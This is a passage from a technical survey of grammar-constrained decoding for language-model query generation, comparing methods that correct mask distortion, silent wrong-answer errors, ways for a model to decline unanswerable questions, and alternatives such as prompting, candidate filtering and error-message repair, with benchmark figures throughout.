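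Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which learns from earlier attempts. The first attempt uses an ordinary mask and probably produces `count(`. The program then works backwards through the query and records how much probability the mask removed at each point. This lowers its estimate of $c$ after `count` to 0.1, so `dcount` has a probability of 0.741 on the second attempt. The estimates start at 1 and never fall below the true values, and the paper proves that they converge on those values.

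ASAp doesn't help a tool that generates one query per question, since its first attempt is the same as ordinary masked decoding. Its estimates also depend on the prompt, so the tool can't simply reuse them for the next question. ASAp improves slowly when a model can make many different mistakes because, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out, it has to encounter each error before correcting for it.

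ASAp can be prohibitively slow for SQL. When Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried it on Spider in *The Parser Already Knows*, one sample took about 84 minutes with the full grammar. Even with a simplified grammar for one of the four queries they tested, ASAp averaged 80 seconds per sample, versus 3.9 seconds with an ordinary mask.

Their alternative, SHIM, estimates $c$ with a small model trained in advance. They draw 1,000 outputs without a mask, record which ones parse, and train the small model to predict whether an output will parse from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the estimate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

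With logistic regression as the estimator, SHIM came closer than the mask to the model's own distribution on three of the four Spider queries, at 4.8 seconds per sample. It did worse than the mask on the fourth, the only one with a join. Özgü and colleagues measured only the distance between distributions, not whether the queries were correct. SHIM must also be trained for each grammar, which could be inconvenient if the grammar contains the names in a schema that often changes.

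### Weighting several candidates

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several queries side by side and corrects their weights as they grow. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it for language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a version that they tested on SQL. It starts with a set of empty queries of equal weight and repeats these steps:

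1. Add one token to each unfinished query, sampled under the mask.
2. Multiply the query's weight by $Z(x)$, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed at that step.
3. Run any checks that are too slow to apply to the whole vocabulary, and set the weight to zero if the query fails.
4. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of queries from the current one in proportion to weight. This copies promising queries and drops weak ones.

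Suppose eight of ten toy queries continue with `count(` and two with `dcount(`. After step 2, each `count(` query has a weight of 0.09 and each `dcount(` query 0.9. The totals are 0.72 and 1.8, so `dcount(` has 71% of the weight, close to the exact 74.1%.

Loula and colleagues tested two Llama models on the Spider questions, with ten candidates per question for the methods that use weights or the slower extra check. Their grammar, taken from Roy and colleagues' benchmark, allows any column in the database, and the extra check tests whether the column belongs to a table in the query. The figures are the weighted average of execution accuracy over the candidates.

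| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 22.4% | 53.1% |
| Mask | 25.0% | 55.9% |
| Mask and column check | 29.9% | 58.1% |
| Mask and corrected weights | 30.1% | 59.7% |
| Mask, corrected weights and column check | 34.8% | 61.8% |
| All of these, with redrawing (step 4) | 34.8% | 62.0% |

For the 8B model, correcting the weights added 3.8 points, more than the 2.8 that the mask had added. The corrected weights also correlated with accuracy, at about 0.8. Redrawing made no significant difference on SQL, so a developer could generate complete queries under an ordinary mask and weight them at the end.

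The extra accuracy takes more computation, since the model writes ten queries instead of one, though the full method also reached 62.0% on the 8B model with five candidates. Loula and colleagues call the gains from weighting modest and suggest that masking may distort the output less in tasks like these than in ordinary prose.

### Beam search compared with voting

Another way to use several candidates is to run them all on the database and return the most common result. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick compared this with beam search on Spider, using the same grammar for both and giving each method a budget of one, two, four or eight candidates. Here are the execution accuracies for two of these budgets:

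| Model size | Beam search, 2 | Vote, 2 | Beam search, 8 | Vote, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.203 | 0.159 | 0.245 | 0.248 |
| 1.5B | 0.482 | 0.348 | 0.505 | 0.450 |
| 3B | 0.516 | 0.469 | 0.562 | 0.513 |
| 7B | 0.648 | 0.615 | 0.654 | 0.640 |

The paper reports that beam search was significantly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and significantly worse in none, although its table shows p-values below 0.05 in 12. Four of the comparisons had a budget of one, so they only compare greedy decoding with a single random draw. The experiment used one family of models and ran each setting once.

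Earlier research on unconstrained reasoning had found that voting beats beam search. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick suggest that their results differ because the grammar leaves too little variety among the candidates, or because a weak model's samples often agree on the same wrong result. They didn't test either explanation.

Distortion could contribute to the second problem. In the toy example, each masked sample has a 77.8% chance of continuing with `count(`. Voting strengthens the mask's bias, because a majority of five samples would choose `count(` 92% of the time. Adding up corrected weights instead of counting votes would avoid this, because one `dcount(` query has a weight of 0.9, while four `count(` queries have a combined weight of 0.36.

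Beam search can also avoid the trap if it ranks candidates by the model's original probabilities. A beam of width 2 keeps both `count` and `dcount`, then ranks `dcount(` first, at 0.20 against 0.07. If the program multiplies the rescaled probabilities instead, `count(` scores higher, at 0.778 against 0.222, and a wider beam doesn't help.

### Going back after a wrong turn

*AdapTrack* reports a real example of the same problem. PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, once had a function `torch.matrix_rank`, which newer versions replace with `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. In a program that needs the rank of a matrix, the model gave the old name a probability of 57.4%, the new name 19.2%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, 0.2%.

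A mask that allows only current functions made `matrix_power` the most likely result, at 57.7%. The mask allowed the token `matrix` because several current functions start with it. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.6% of its probability on `rank`. The mask blocked `rank`, and most of the remaining probability was on `power`.

Li and colleagues let the decoder go back and change its earlier choice. It keeps estimates of $c$, as ASAp does, but applies them to the query in progress. In the toy example, it works like this:

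1. The decoder samples `count`, which has a masked probability of 0.778.
2. It finds that 90% of the probability after `count` is on an illegal token, and lowers the probability that `count` should have had to 0.259.
3. It keeps `count` with a probability of 0.259 / 0.778, or one third. Otherwise it deletes `count` and writes `dcount`.

Overall, `count` is kept in 0.778 × 1/3 = 25.9% of cases, the same as its share in the model's own distribution. *IterGen*, the rollback tool described earlier, backtracks only after writing a name that doesn't exist. *AdapTrack* can also abandon a legal path that the model would probably not have followed without the mask.

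The main test used 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that have longer names in version 2. With version 2 installed, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the correct name in 7.2% of cases without a mask, 18.4% with one and 54.9% with *AdapTrack*. On 1,000 real program files that use these functions, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%.

Li and colleagues chose these tests because they expected models to use the old names, so the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. On average, the method ran the language model 20% more often than masked decoding when the old names were valid and 60% more often when they weren't. Going back at most eight tokens gave nearly the full benefit. Li and colleagues didn't test database queries, but a dialect with renamed functions would present the same problem.

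### Training the model under the grammar

The other remedies do extra work for each query or keep a separate correction beside the model. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, instead train the model to make better choices under the mask, so that it can use ordinary greedy decoding afterwards. The training needs example inputs but no correct answers. For each input $x$, the model writes three random outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output $y$:

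$$r(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R_{\text{direct}}(x,y)}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}} + \lambda\,\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}(x,y)}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

$R_{\text{direct}}$ is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. $R_{\text{reverse}}$ is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, so it is low if the output has lost information. The two $\sigma$ values put the scores on a common scale, and $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets their relative weight. Training then makes an output more likely if it scores above the average of the other three, and less likely otherwise.

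Tuccio and colleagues calculate both scores without the mask, because rescaled probabilities can make an unlikely output look likely. For the toy query, the direct score would favour `dcount(`. The reverse score probably would too, since a model could more easily reconstruct a question about distinct addresses from `dcount(ip)` than from `count()`.

The experiments covered translation into a written form of sign language, classification of scientific abstracts and recognition of names in text, but not query languages. Across these tasks and three Llama models, training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over masked greedy decoding. Training matched or beat beam search with the untrained model on the first two tasks. On name recognition, beam search did better for all three models, scoring 85.7 against 78.7 for the largest.

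Changing the grammar means repeating the training. The training might be worthwhile for a fixed dialect, but repeating it for a grammar that includes each customer's field names would take a lot of compute.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Researchers also disagree about what happens when a model has to answer in a fixed format from its first word. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions significantly reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also deals with reasoning under constraints. Tuccio and colleagues cite both papers when they warn that valid output may have the wrong meaning.

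Much of the evidence from Tam and colleagues doesn't involve masking. Some of their tests only asked for a format in the prompt, and others used "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. In one JSON-mode test, which asked for the last letters of several words joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning in every response. Since a model writes from left to right, the reasoning couldn't influence the answer.

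The most relevant test used GPT-4o-mini with a strictly enforced JSON Schema:

| Task | Free text | JSON requested in prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema did better than the other two JSON methods on all three tasks. It did slightly worse than free text on two tasks and better on one. The largest loss, 2.9 points in mathematics, was smaller than the standard deviation of about 4 points in the free-text score when the prompt's wording changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues got a similar result with Mistral 7B, also on school mathematics, where a mask that handled token boundaries properly did not reduce accuracy.

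These results suggest that the harm comes mostly from leaving the model no room to reason before answering, and less from the mask itself. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of possible answers. The tests use models from 2024 and don't include query writing, which combines reasoning and classification because the model has to work out what the question means and also choose names from a list.

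### Reasoning freely and masking only the query

A mask that applies from the first token forces the model to write its query without any preparation. Two of the arrangements described earlier avoid this: an engine that applies the mask only after an agreed marker, and a grammar that covers only the text sent to a tool. There are two other ways to let the model reason first:

- A JSON Schema has a field for reasoning followed by a field for the query, and the engine enforces that order.
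- The model answers in free text, and a second call converts the answer into the required format.

A JSON Schema that accepts any text in the query field guarantees valid JSON but doesn't prevent invented syntax in the query, so the developer has to constrain that field too.

Tam and colleagues found that the two-call method gave most models nearly the same accuracy as free text. Accuracy was slightly lower for Llama 3 8B because the conversion sometimes introduced errors. The second call also takes extra time.

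Reasoning before writing the query can reduce distortion because it changes the model's probabilities before the mask applies. Suppose the model notes that this language counts distinct values with `dcount`, and the probability of `dcount` after `summarize` rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while `count` falls to 0.1. With the mask, `dcount(` then has a probability of 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889. But if the model settles on `count_distinct` in its notes, the mask still turns it into `count()`.

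## Errors that remain when every name is real

When a mask blocks an invented name, the model has to write another name instead. That name may be the one the user needed, or a real name with the wrong meaning. In the second case, the query returns a plausible wrong answer instead of an error message.

### What replaces a blocked name

Suppose an analyst asks for "failed logins by country". The table `logins` has no field for the country, so no query on it can answer the question. Without a closed list of fields, the model writes the first query below. With one, it writes the second:

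```
logins | where result == "fail" | summarize count() by country   -> error: no field "country"
logins | where result == "fail" | summarize count() by ip        -> runs, one row per address
```

From the error message, the analyst learns that the data doesn't include countries. The second query returns a table of counts that looks much like the one the analyst wanted. Someone who reads the column heading may notice the difference, but an automatic alert that uses only the numbers won't detect it.

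Suppose the model gave `country`, a field that doesn't exist, a probability of 0.90 after `by`, with 0.06 on `ip`, 0.03 on `user` and 0.01 on other illegal tokens. The mask raises `ip` to 0.06 / 0.09 = 0.667. The finished query doesn't show that the model had given `country` a much higher probability.

The invented field `status` was different because the table had the same information under the name `result`, and the mask led the model to that field. A mask can't distinguish a wrong name for something the table has from a sensible name for something it lacks.

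A decoder could at least record how much probability it removed. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a paper on when models should decline to call a software tool, calls this the masked mass. It is 0.91 in the `country` example, which could trigger a warning. But it was also 0.70 when the mask correctly replaced `status` with `result`, so a warning based on it would stop some good queries too.

Replacement works well when the answer is in the table. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of correct results on 60 simple Spider queries from 70% to 100% with a mask that allowed only the selected table's columns. None of these questions asked for something the table lacked, so the `country` error couldn't occur.

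Masking can also remove silent errors in languages that, like jq, don't report an invented name. Zhang and colleagues found that 8 of the 11 classes of error they observed in CMake, a language for configuring how software is built, produced no message. For example, a misspelled variable becomes empty text.

### The limits of what a mask can enforce

Zhang and colleagues also set out which properties a mask can guarantee when it works from a list of the names available at each point:

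| Property | Example of an error | Can the mask prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | `by country` | Yes |
| Type | `hourofday(user)` | Yes, if the list records types |
| Declaration before use | `by hour`, when no earlier stage defines `hour` | Yes |
| Fixed attributes | An array of the wrong shape | Yes, if the attribute never changes |
| Meaning and correct values | `count()` instead of `dcount(ip)` | Not in general |
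| Termination | A recursive query that never ends | Not in general |
| Changing attributes | Reading a block of memory before the program has filled it | Not in general |

The limits on meaning and termination follow from two results. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. The halting problem is the special case where the question is whether a program ever stops.

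A mask can still enforce simpler rules that prevent some of these errors. For example, the `WALK` mode in the ISO standard for graph queries lets a path visit the same node repeatedly, so a graph with a loop contains infinitely many walks. The standard requires either a maximum length or a restriction such as "shortest path only", and the decoder of Mandarapu and Kunkunuru blocks walks with neither.

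It is harder to ensure that a query means what the analyst intended, even in a language as small as the toy one, where every query terminates. The choice between `count()` and `dcount(ip)` depends on the analyst's question, which neither the grammar nor the schema contains.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on programs for the attention calculation inside language models. With a mask that checked only the kind of array, the model chose an array of the wrong shape in 2.5% of cases. This error became impossible when the mask also checked shape. In another test of this task, all eight programs compiled under the mask, but only 62% computed the right numbers.

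The researchers observed 15 classes of error on the private table library they had designed to differ from pandas, and their grammars could exclude 13 of them. The remaining errors concerned the meaning of values or the order in which a program must call certain functions.

A mask wouldn't necessarily prevent 13 out of 15 errors in practice, because some classes are more common than others. The researchers also tested whether the grammars rejected faulty code, not whether a model using them wrote correct programs. A library built to provoke confusion with pandas probably also leads to an unusually large share of errors that a mask can catch.

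*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found a similar division in JSON output from five small models. Without a mask, between 78.6% and 92.9% of outputs matched the required schema, depending on the model. With a mask, all outputs did. The mask prevented misplaced fields and wrong types, such as the text `"4.98"` in place of the number 4.98, but not misinterpretations of the instruction.

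### Legal queries with wrong results

A query can compare the right field with a value that never occurs in it. In the toy language, `result == "failed"` is valid but matches no rows, because the table contains `"fail"` instead. Shen and colleagues found this error in a query on a column whose only values are "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted".

A closed list of values can prevent such mismatches in fields with only a few possible values, but it isn't practical for dates or amounts. It also can't stop the model from picking `"ok"` when the user meant `"fail"`.

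In another of their examples, the database stores lap speeds as text, so a query for the highest speed sorts them in alphabetical order and ranks "99" above "200". A mask that tracks types could forbid taking the maximum of a text column, but it would also block legitimate requests, such as one for the name that comes last alphabetically.

A join combines rows from two tables, and an unnecessary or incorrect one changes the number of rows. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru describe a request for the two power generators with the highest capacity. The model's query also joined each generator to the substations it feeds. A generator that feeds several substations appeared several times, so it could take both places in the result.

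A wrong join can produce a plausible result. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), a paper on detecting errors in generated SQL, the correct answer was 26, but the generated query returned 0. With its conditions corrected, the query would still have returned 23 because of a wrong join. A user might be suspicious of a zero, but probably not of 23.

**Directions.** Relations in a graph have a direction. A mask that knows the schema can block a team that plays for a player, but it can't choose a direction when both ends have the same type:

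```
MATCH (a:Person {name: "Ann"})-[:MANAGES]->(b:Person) RETURN b.name   -> people Ann manages
MATCH (a:Person {name: "Ann"})<-[:MANAGES]-(b:Person) RETURN b.name   -> people who manage Ann
```

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's server checks each arrow's direction against the schema. This catches a reversed `PLAYS_FOR`, but both queries above would pass.

**Aggregations.** Shen and colleagues list queries that count the wrong thing, sort by the wrong column or sort in the wrong direction. A contradictory condition inside a count is especially easy to miss. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru give this example:

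```
MATCH (a:Generator) WHERE a.fuel = "Solar" AND a.fuel = "Hydro" RETURN count(a)
```

The count is always zero because a generator's fuel can't equal both values. Their verifier had accepted any query that returned at least one row, so it accepted this one, which returns a single row containing 0. They changed the verifier to reject a lone count of zero. That rule would apparently also reject correct counts of zero, such as the answer to "How many failed logins did Ann have?" when she had none.

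The software around the model can also introduce silent errors. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's database, the program that extracts Cypher from a model's reply stops reading if a line begins with `AND`. A query with its second condition on a new line would therefore lose that condition and could still run. Their server avoids this by making the model write each clause on one line.

### Giving the model a legal way to decline

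If the grammar contains only queries, the model has to answer every question with a query. A developer can add other kinds of answer:

```
answer ::= query | "ask" STRING | "cannot_answer" STRING
```

For the question about countries, the model could then write `cannot_answer "logins has no country field"`. But it would have to choose this branch at the start, because once it has started with `logins`, the mask allows only the rest of a query.

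To let the model decline later, the developer could add an escape to the list of fields:

```
field ::= "user" | "ip" | "time" | "result" | "missing" "(" STRING ")"
```

The model could now finish its query with `by missing("country")`. A program would detect the marker, block the query and show the analyst what is missing.

Allowing these answers in the grammar doesn't mean the model will probably choose them. If the model gives `missing` a probability of 0.001 after `by` and gives `ip` 0.06, greedy decoding still picks `ip`. The developer would have to explain the option in the prompt or train the model to use it.

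There appears to be no published test of such a branch in a masked query grammar. The closest evidence comes from *PremiseSQL* (2026), in which Lin, Li and colleagues asked 16 models for JSON with one field for either SQL or `null` and another for the reason. Nothing restricted the names in the SQL. The test paired each of 1,800 flawed questions with the valid question the researchers had made it from. The table shows averages for three versions of the prompt.

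| What the prompt says about the question | Flaws detected | Valid questions that got SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| It may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| It is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

With the first prompt, the models could already return `null` but rarely did. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49.2% of the flaws. The third prompt makes a statement that is false for the valid questions, and many models responded as if it were true. Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for only 0.4% of those questions.

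Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview handled the trade-off best. With the second prompt, it detected 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the valid questions.

The 200 questions that need a table, column or relation missing from the supplied schema are the most relevant to the `country` problem. With the second prompt, the models detected 58.6% of these, compared with 97.2% of the questions that contradicted themselves and 24.2% of the ambiguous ones.

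Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 responses in which a model failed to recognise the flaw. In 72.6% of them, the model made an unsupported assumption or substituted something else for what the user requested. Models therefore replace missing information with something similar even without a mask. A closed list forces this substitution in cases where the model would otherwise have written the missing name and caused an error.

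Models do better when the prompt explains the alternatives. In *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), ten models could respond with SQL, a clarifying question or an explanation of why the question can't be answered from the data. On questions about BIRD databases, their explanations for unanswerable questions were correct 82.4% of the time when the models first classified the question themselves, and 89.7% of the time when the prompt gave the correct category.

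These rates may be too optimistic for ordinary use. Only 2 of the 13 equal-sized groups contained answerable questions, and the researchers had discarded any "unanswerable" question for which a model found a correct query. A real tool probably receives many more answerable questions, so wrongly declining to answer would matter more.

The same experiment shows why the grammar should also let the model ask a clarifying question. Models treated about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When they knew the correct category but had to respond at once, they got 20.3% of the ambiguous BIRD questions right, compared with 64.6% when they could first question a simulated user.

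Models also have difficulty declining to answer when the missing item is a value. *Query Carefully* (2025) reports trouble detecting questions about missing values and questions that could refer to several columns or values. Stronger reasoning may not help. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of mostly general questions and found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average.

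Another design keeps the list of permitted concepts but lets the system refuse requests. In one form of semantic layer, a company defines its measures and categories in software that turns requests for them into SQL and returns an error if a request mentions anything undefined. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by dbt Labs in which failures with a semantic layer were typically refusals, while failures with directly generated SQL were wrong numbers presented confidently. Both dbt Labs and the researchers' own company sell semantic layers.

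### Measuring visible and silent failures

Execution accuracy can't show whether a constraint has turned an error message into a wrong answer, because both score zero. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, recommends reporting how often structured output is valid, how often it is right, and how often it is valid but wrong. In that study, enforcing a JSON schema on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters made all their output valid but their answers less accurate.

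For SQL, the share of silent errors, or queries that ran but gave the wrong result, can be calculated from figures in several papers. It is the share of queries that ran minus the share that returned the right result. The table shows it for the Spider results of three systems described earlier. The starting point is unconstrained generation for PICARD and Synchromesh, and a grammar mask for IterGen.

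| Model and added constraint | Failed to run | Ran, wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, PICARD | 12% → 2% | 13.6% → 18.7% | 74.4% → 79.3% |
| Codex, Synchromesh | 27% → 15% | 17% → 24% | 56% → 61% |
| GPT-3 13B, Synchromesh | 57% → 34% | 27% → 46% | 16% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IterGen | 71.7% → 35.3% | 19.1% → 38.7% | 9.2% → 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IterGen | 39.3% → 20.0% | 28.0% → 29.3% | 32.7% → 50.7% |
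| Llama-3-8B, IterGen | 12.4% → 10.5% | 41.2% → 41.9% | 46.4% → 47.6% |

In every row, the constraint increased both right answers and silent errors. With PICARD, each group grew by about 5 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly all of the increase was in right answers, but with the small GPT-3 model, silent errors grew almost five times as much as right answers. These are net changes, so they don't show what happened to individual queries.

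Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an error message 0, and a silent wrong answer −*c*. A constraint then improves the total if

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} > c\,\Delta_{\text{silent}}$$

where the two symbols $\Delta$ stand for the increases in right answers and silent errors. PICARD's constraint is worthwhile if *c* is below about 0.96, the small GPT-3 model's only if it is below 0.21, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's as long as it is below about 14. In security work, where a wrong answer can hide an attack, *c* could easily be greater than 1.

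Some training methods reward a wrong answer more than an error. Jian and colleagues give a model a reward of 1.0 for a query that returns the right result, 0.2 for one that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that fails. The partial credit may help a weak model learn, but it also trains the model to favor wrong answers over errors.

A pilot experiment by Jian and colleagues shows a similar shift between kinds of error, although it used no mask. As stricter rules for looking up the schema made invented names rarer, the number of queries with the right tables and columns but faulty logic rose from 268 to 330. They interpret this as the next difficulty becoming visible once the model has identified the schema. Some of these queries may have had faulty logic all along, hidden by an invented name. Selecting real but incorrect tables or columns remained a common error in all three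 versions.

Test data can also hide silent errors. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru prove that if a graph has no loops and only one route between any two connected nodes, all sixteen path modes in the ISO standard return the same paths. A model that ignores the requested mode would still get a perfect score on such a graph. For their own tests, they therefore wrote a deliberately wrong query for each of 260 questions and checked that its result differed from that of the correct query.

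These measurements don't show how often a mask causes a wrong answer when the requested data is missing, because every Spider question in the table has an answer. A researcher could test this by running Lin and colleagues' questions with missing schema items, with and without a closed list of names and with and without a permitted way to decline, then counting errors, refusals and silent wrong answers. Running the valid versions of the same questions would show how many good queries are lost when the model can decline.

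## Prompting, checking and repair compared with masking

Besides masking, a developer can reduce invented syntax by putting the real names in the prompt, training the model on the query language, discarding faulty queries, sending them back for repair, or having a program fill in the names afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared some of these methods by having Qwen3-0.6B write the same 60 simple Spider queries with each one. Every prompt contained the schema.

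| Method | Right result | Invented columns | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Legal columns of the selected table listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Up to four tries if a query fails to run | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Mask that allows only those columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

Listing the legal columns in the prompt gave more than three quarters of the mask's improvement, and it works with any model. The mask produced 60 correct queries and the list produced 56, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test). The mask's result of zero invented columns is more reliable because it follows from how the mask works.

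Retrying helped less than it would have if each try were independent. Assuming each of the 11 invented columns was in a different query, the model invented a column 18% of the time. At that rate, four independent tries would all fail in only about one case in 900, but five inventions remained, evidently because the model tended to fail again on the same questions.

The test is too small and its queries are too short and simple to settle which method is best. A frontier model would probably invent fewer columns without a mask, leaving less for any of the methods to correct. It might still invent some, since GPT-5 failed the column check on about one in seven KQL queries even with the schema in its prompt.

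### Retrieved documentation, a mask, or both

Maninger and colleagues ran a larger comparison on requests to web services, where a model must get the address, method and arguments right. Their main test had 395 tasks, one for each operation that Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack offer. For each task, a search program could add the documentation of the five most likely operations to the prompt, and these included the right operation 95.2% of the time. Another program converted the same documentation into regular expressions, which were used to build the mask.

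The model wrote the whole request in one version of the test. In the other, the prompt included the right address and method, and the model added only the arguments. The table shows the average share of correct requests for the open models.

| Method | Whole request | Arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 26% |
| Retrieved documentation | 22% | about 26% |
| Mask | 28% | 57% |

These averages leave out models that produced no working code. Without a mask, that excludes the Llama 3.1 models and all but one of the Qwen2.5-Coder models on whole requests. These models produced working code with the mask, so they count towards the masked average, and the table probably understates how much the mask helped the group.

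Retrieval reduced invented operations by 82% and requests with invented arguments by 60%, while the mask eliminated both. But retrieval did not improve correctness when the model had to write only the arguments. The documentation led many models to add optional arguments that the task didn't need. For example, they often included `opt_pretty`, which makes Asana's responses easier for a person to read and appears in the documentation of every Asana operation. Because `opt_pretty` is a real argument, neither the documentation nor the mask prevents this error.

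Adding documentation to the mask raised correctness on whole requests by a further 43%, but lowered it by 14% when the model wrote only the arguments. Documentation therefore helped models choose the right operation, but then led them to use too much of it. The best score on whole requests was 67%, from DeepSeek-Coder 33B with both the mask and documentation. GPT-4o, which the researchers could not mask, scored 58% with only the task description.

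A second test used 28 tasks from real programs on GitHub, mostly involving well-known services. Without either method, the models that produced working code averaged 47% on whole requests. The mask still raised the average, but 6 of 23 models did worse with it.

### Tips, training and a second model for KQL

Muzammil and colleagues tested several alternatives to masking on their 230 security questions. Most of the tests used DeepSeek Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, with table descriptions and two example queries in the prompt. The table shows the share of queries that parse, the share that pass the column check, and the total cost of all 230.

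| Method | Parses | Columns exist | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table descriptions and examples | 0.862 | 0.710 | $0.127 |
| Also tips on common syntax errors | 0.924 | 0.753 | $0.240 |
| Also tips on column errors | 0.869 | 0.600 | $0.257 |
| Syntax tips and training on 800 examples | 0.911 | 0.726 | $0.260 |
| The same, with explanations in the training data | 0.909 | 0.716 | $0.260 |
| Repair by a second model, without the schema | 0.830 | 0.537 | $0.266 |
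| Repair by a second model, with the schema | 0.987 | 0.906 | $0.213 |

The researchers wrote the tips after running Microsoft's parser on the model's queries and counting the errors. The first set included instructions to return a single query and to put operators between their operands. It cut parser errors from 427 to 210.

The second set instructed the model to use only columns from the supplied tables, but undefined columns became more common. A small model can apparently be given such a rule and still be unable to check its own query against it, a check that a mask performs for the model.

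Training didn't help either, as the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one when both used the prompt with syntax tips. But in the LogQL experiment described earlier, training on about 200 examples roughly tripled GPT-4o's accuracy. Training may have added less for KQL because the prompt already contained the tables' column names. Training also has to be repeated when names change, whereas a prompt or a closed list only needs to be updated.

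The best method was to have DeepSeek Coder draft each query and Gemini 2.0 Flash correct it. This worked only when Gemini was given the relevant tables. Without them, 53.7% of the corrected queries passed the column check, a lower share than DeepSeek Coder achieved alone. Apparently, a second model without the schema can replace real names with invented ones.

Muzammil and colleagues emphasise that this two-model method cost far less than GPT-4o, which scored 0.878 on the column check for $2.998. However, the method cost twice as much as Gemini alone, which scored nine points lower, at 0.812, for $0.107.

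Even the corrected queries often searched for the wrong thing. Their filter columns had an average similarity of only 0.537 to those in the reference queries. In the paper's worked example, Gemini repairs a line that doesn't parse, but the finished query reads the right table and filters on the wrong column.

### Discarding faulty candidates

Another option is to generate several queries, discard the ones that fail a check and choose among the rest. Ozsoy tested this on 789 questions for three Neo4j databases. The program first drops candidates to which the model gave low confidence. It then drops those that an openCypher parser rejects, then those in which a relation points the wrong way according to the schema. Finally, the remaining candidates vote. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B with moderately varied candidates:

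| Filters | Ran | Syntax errors | Other errors | No query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 136 | 29 | 11 |
| Confidence | 85.4% | 80 | 34 | 1 |
| Confidence and grammar | 86.7% | 43 | 38 | 24 |
| Confidence, grammar and direction | 84.0% | 55 | 35 | 36 |

Most of the rise from 77.6% to 86.7% came from the confidence filter and the vote. The grammar filter removed 37 more syntax errors, but 23 more questions ended up with no query because every candidate had failed, and the number of other errors rose by four. The net gain was ten questions. (Some of the remaining syntax errors come from the mismatch between openCypher and Neo4j's own dialect.)

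The grammar filter helped more when the candidates were worse. With Qwen2.5 7B and more varied candidates, it raised the share of queries that ran from 78.4% to 84.5%. A simpler check for unbalanced brackets and repeated keywords did not change the share that ran in the test shown above.

The direction filter lowered the share of queries that ran and was the worst filter by that measure, but it improved the results the most. Ozsoy scored each result by how much its text overlapped with the reference result. The score was 0.199 without any filters, and the direction filter raised it from 0.235 to 0.298.

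A filter can leave a question unanswered, whereas a mask always leads the model towards some legal query. If wrong answers cause serious problems, an empty response may be better. But a filter can select only from what the model has written. If every candidate uses the invented function `count_distinct`, the filter discards them all, while a mask would at least force the model to use a real function. Generating many candidates also takes more computation, and Ozsoy didn't measure how much time the method adds.

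### Repair from error messages

Instead of discarding a faulty query, a program can send it back to the model with an explanation. The faulty draft from the toy language shows why the explanation matters:

```
logins | filter status == "fail" | summarize count_distinct(ip) by user
```

A parser that stops at the first error reports `filter` and then `count_distinct`, and the database reports `status` only after that. The repair takes three rounds, and the model may make a new mistake in each. A validator that checks every name can report all three at once:

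```
filter          is not a stage. Use: where, extend, summarize
status          is not a field of logins. Use: user, ip, time, result
count_distinct  is not an aggregate. Use: count, dcount
```

Mishra and colleagues built a validator of this kind for column names in Oracle SQL. It works as follows:

1. It reads the tables and columns from the live database when the server starts.
2. It finds the short name that the query gives each table, such as `O` for `ORDERS`.
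3. It looks up every column that follows a short name and a dot.
4. If only a predictable prefix is missing, it corrects the column itself, for example from `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE`.
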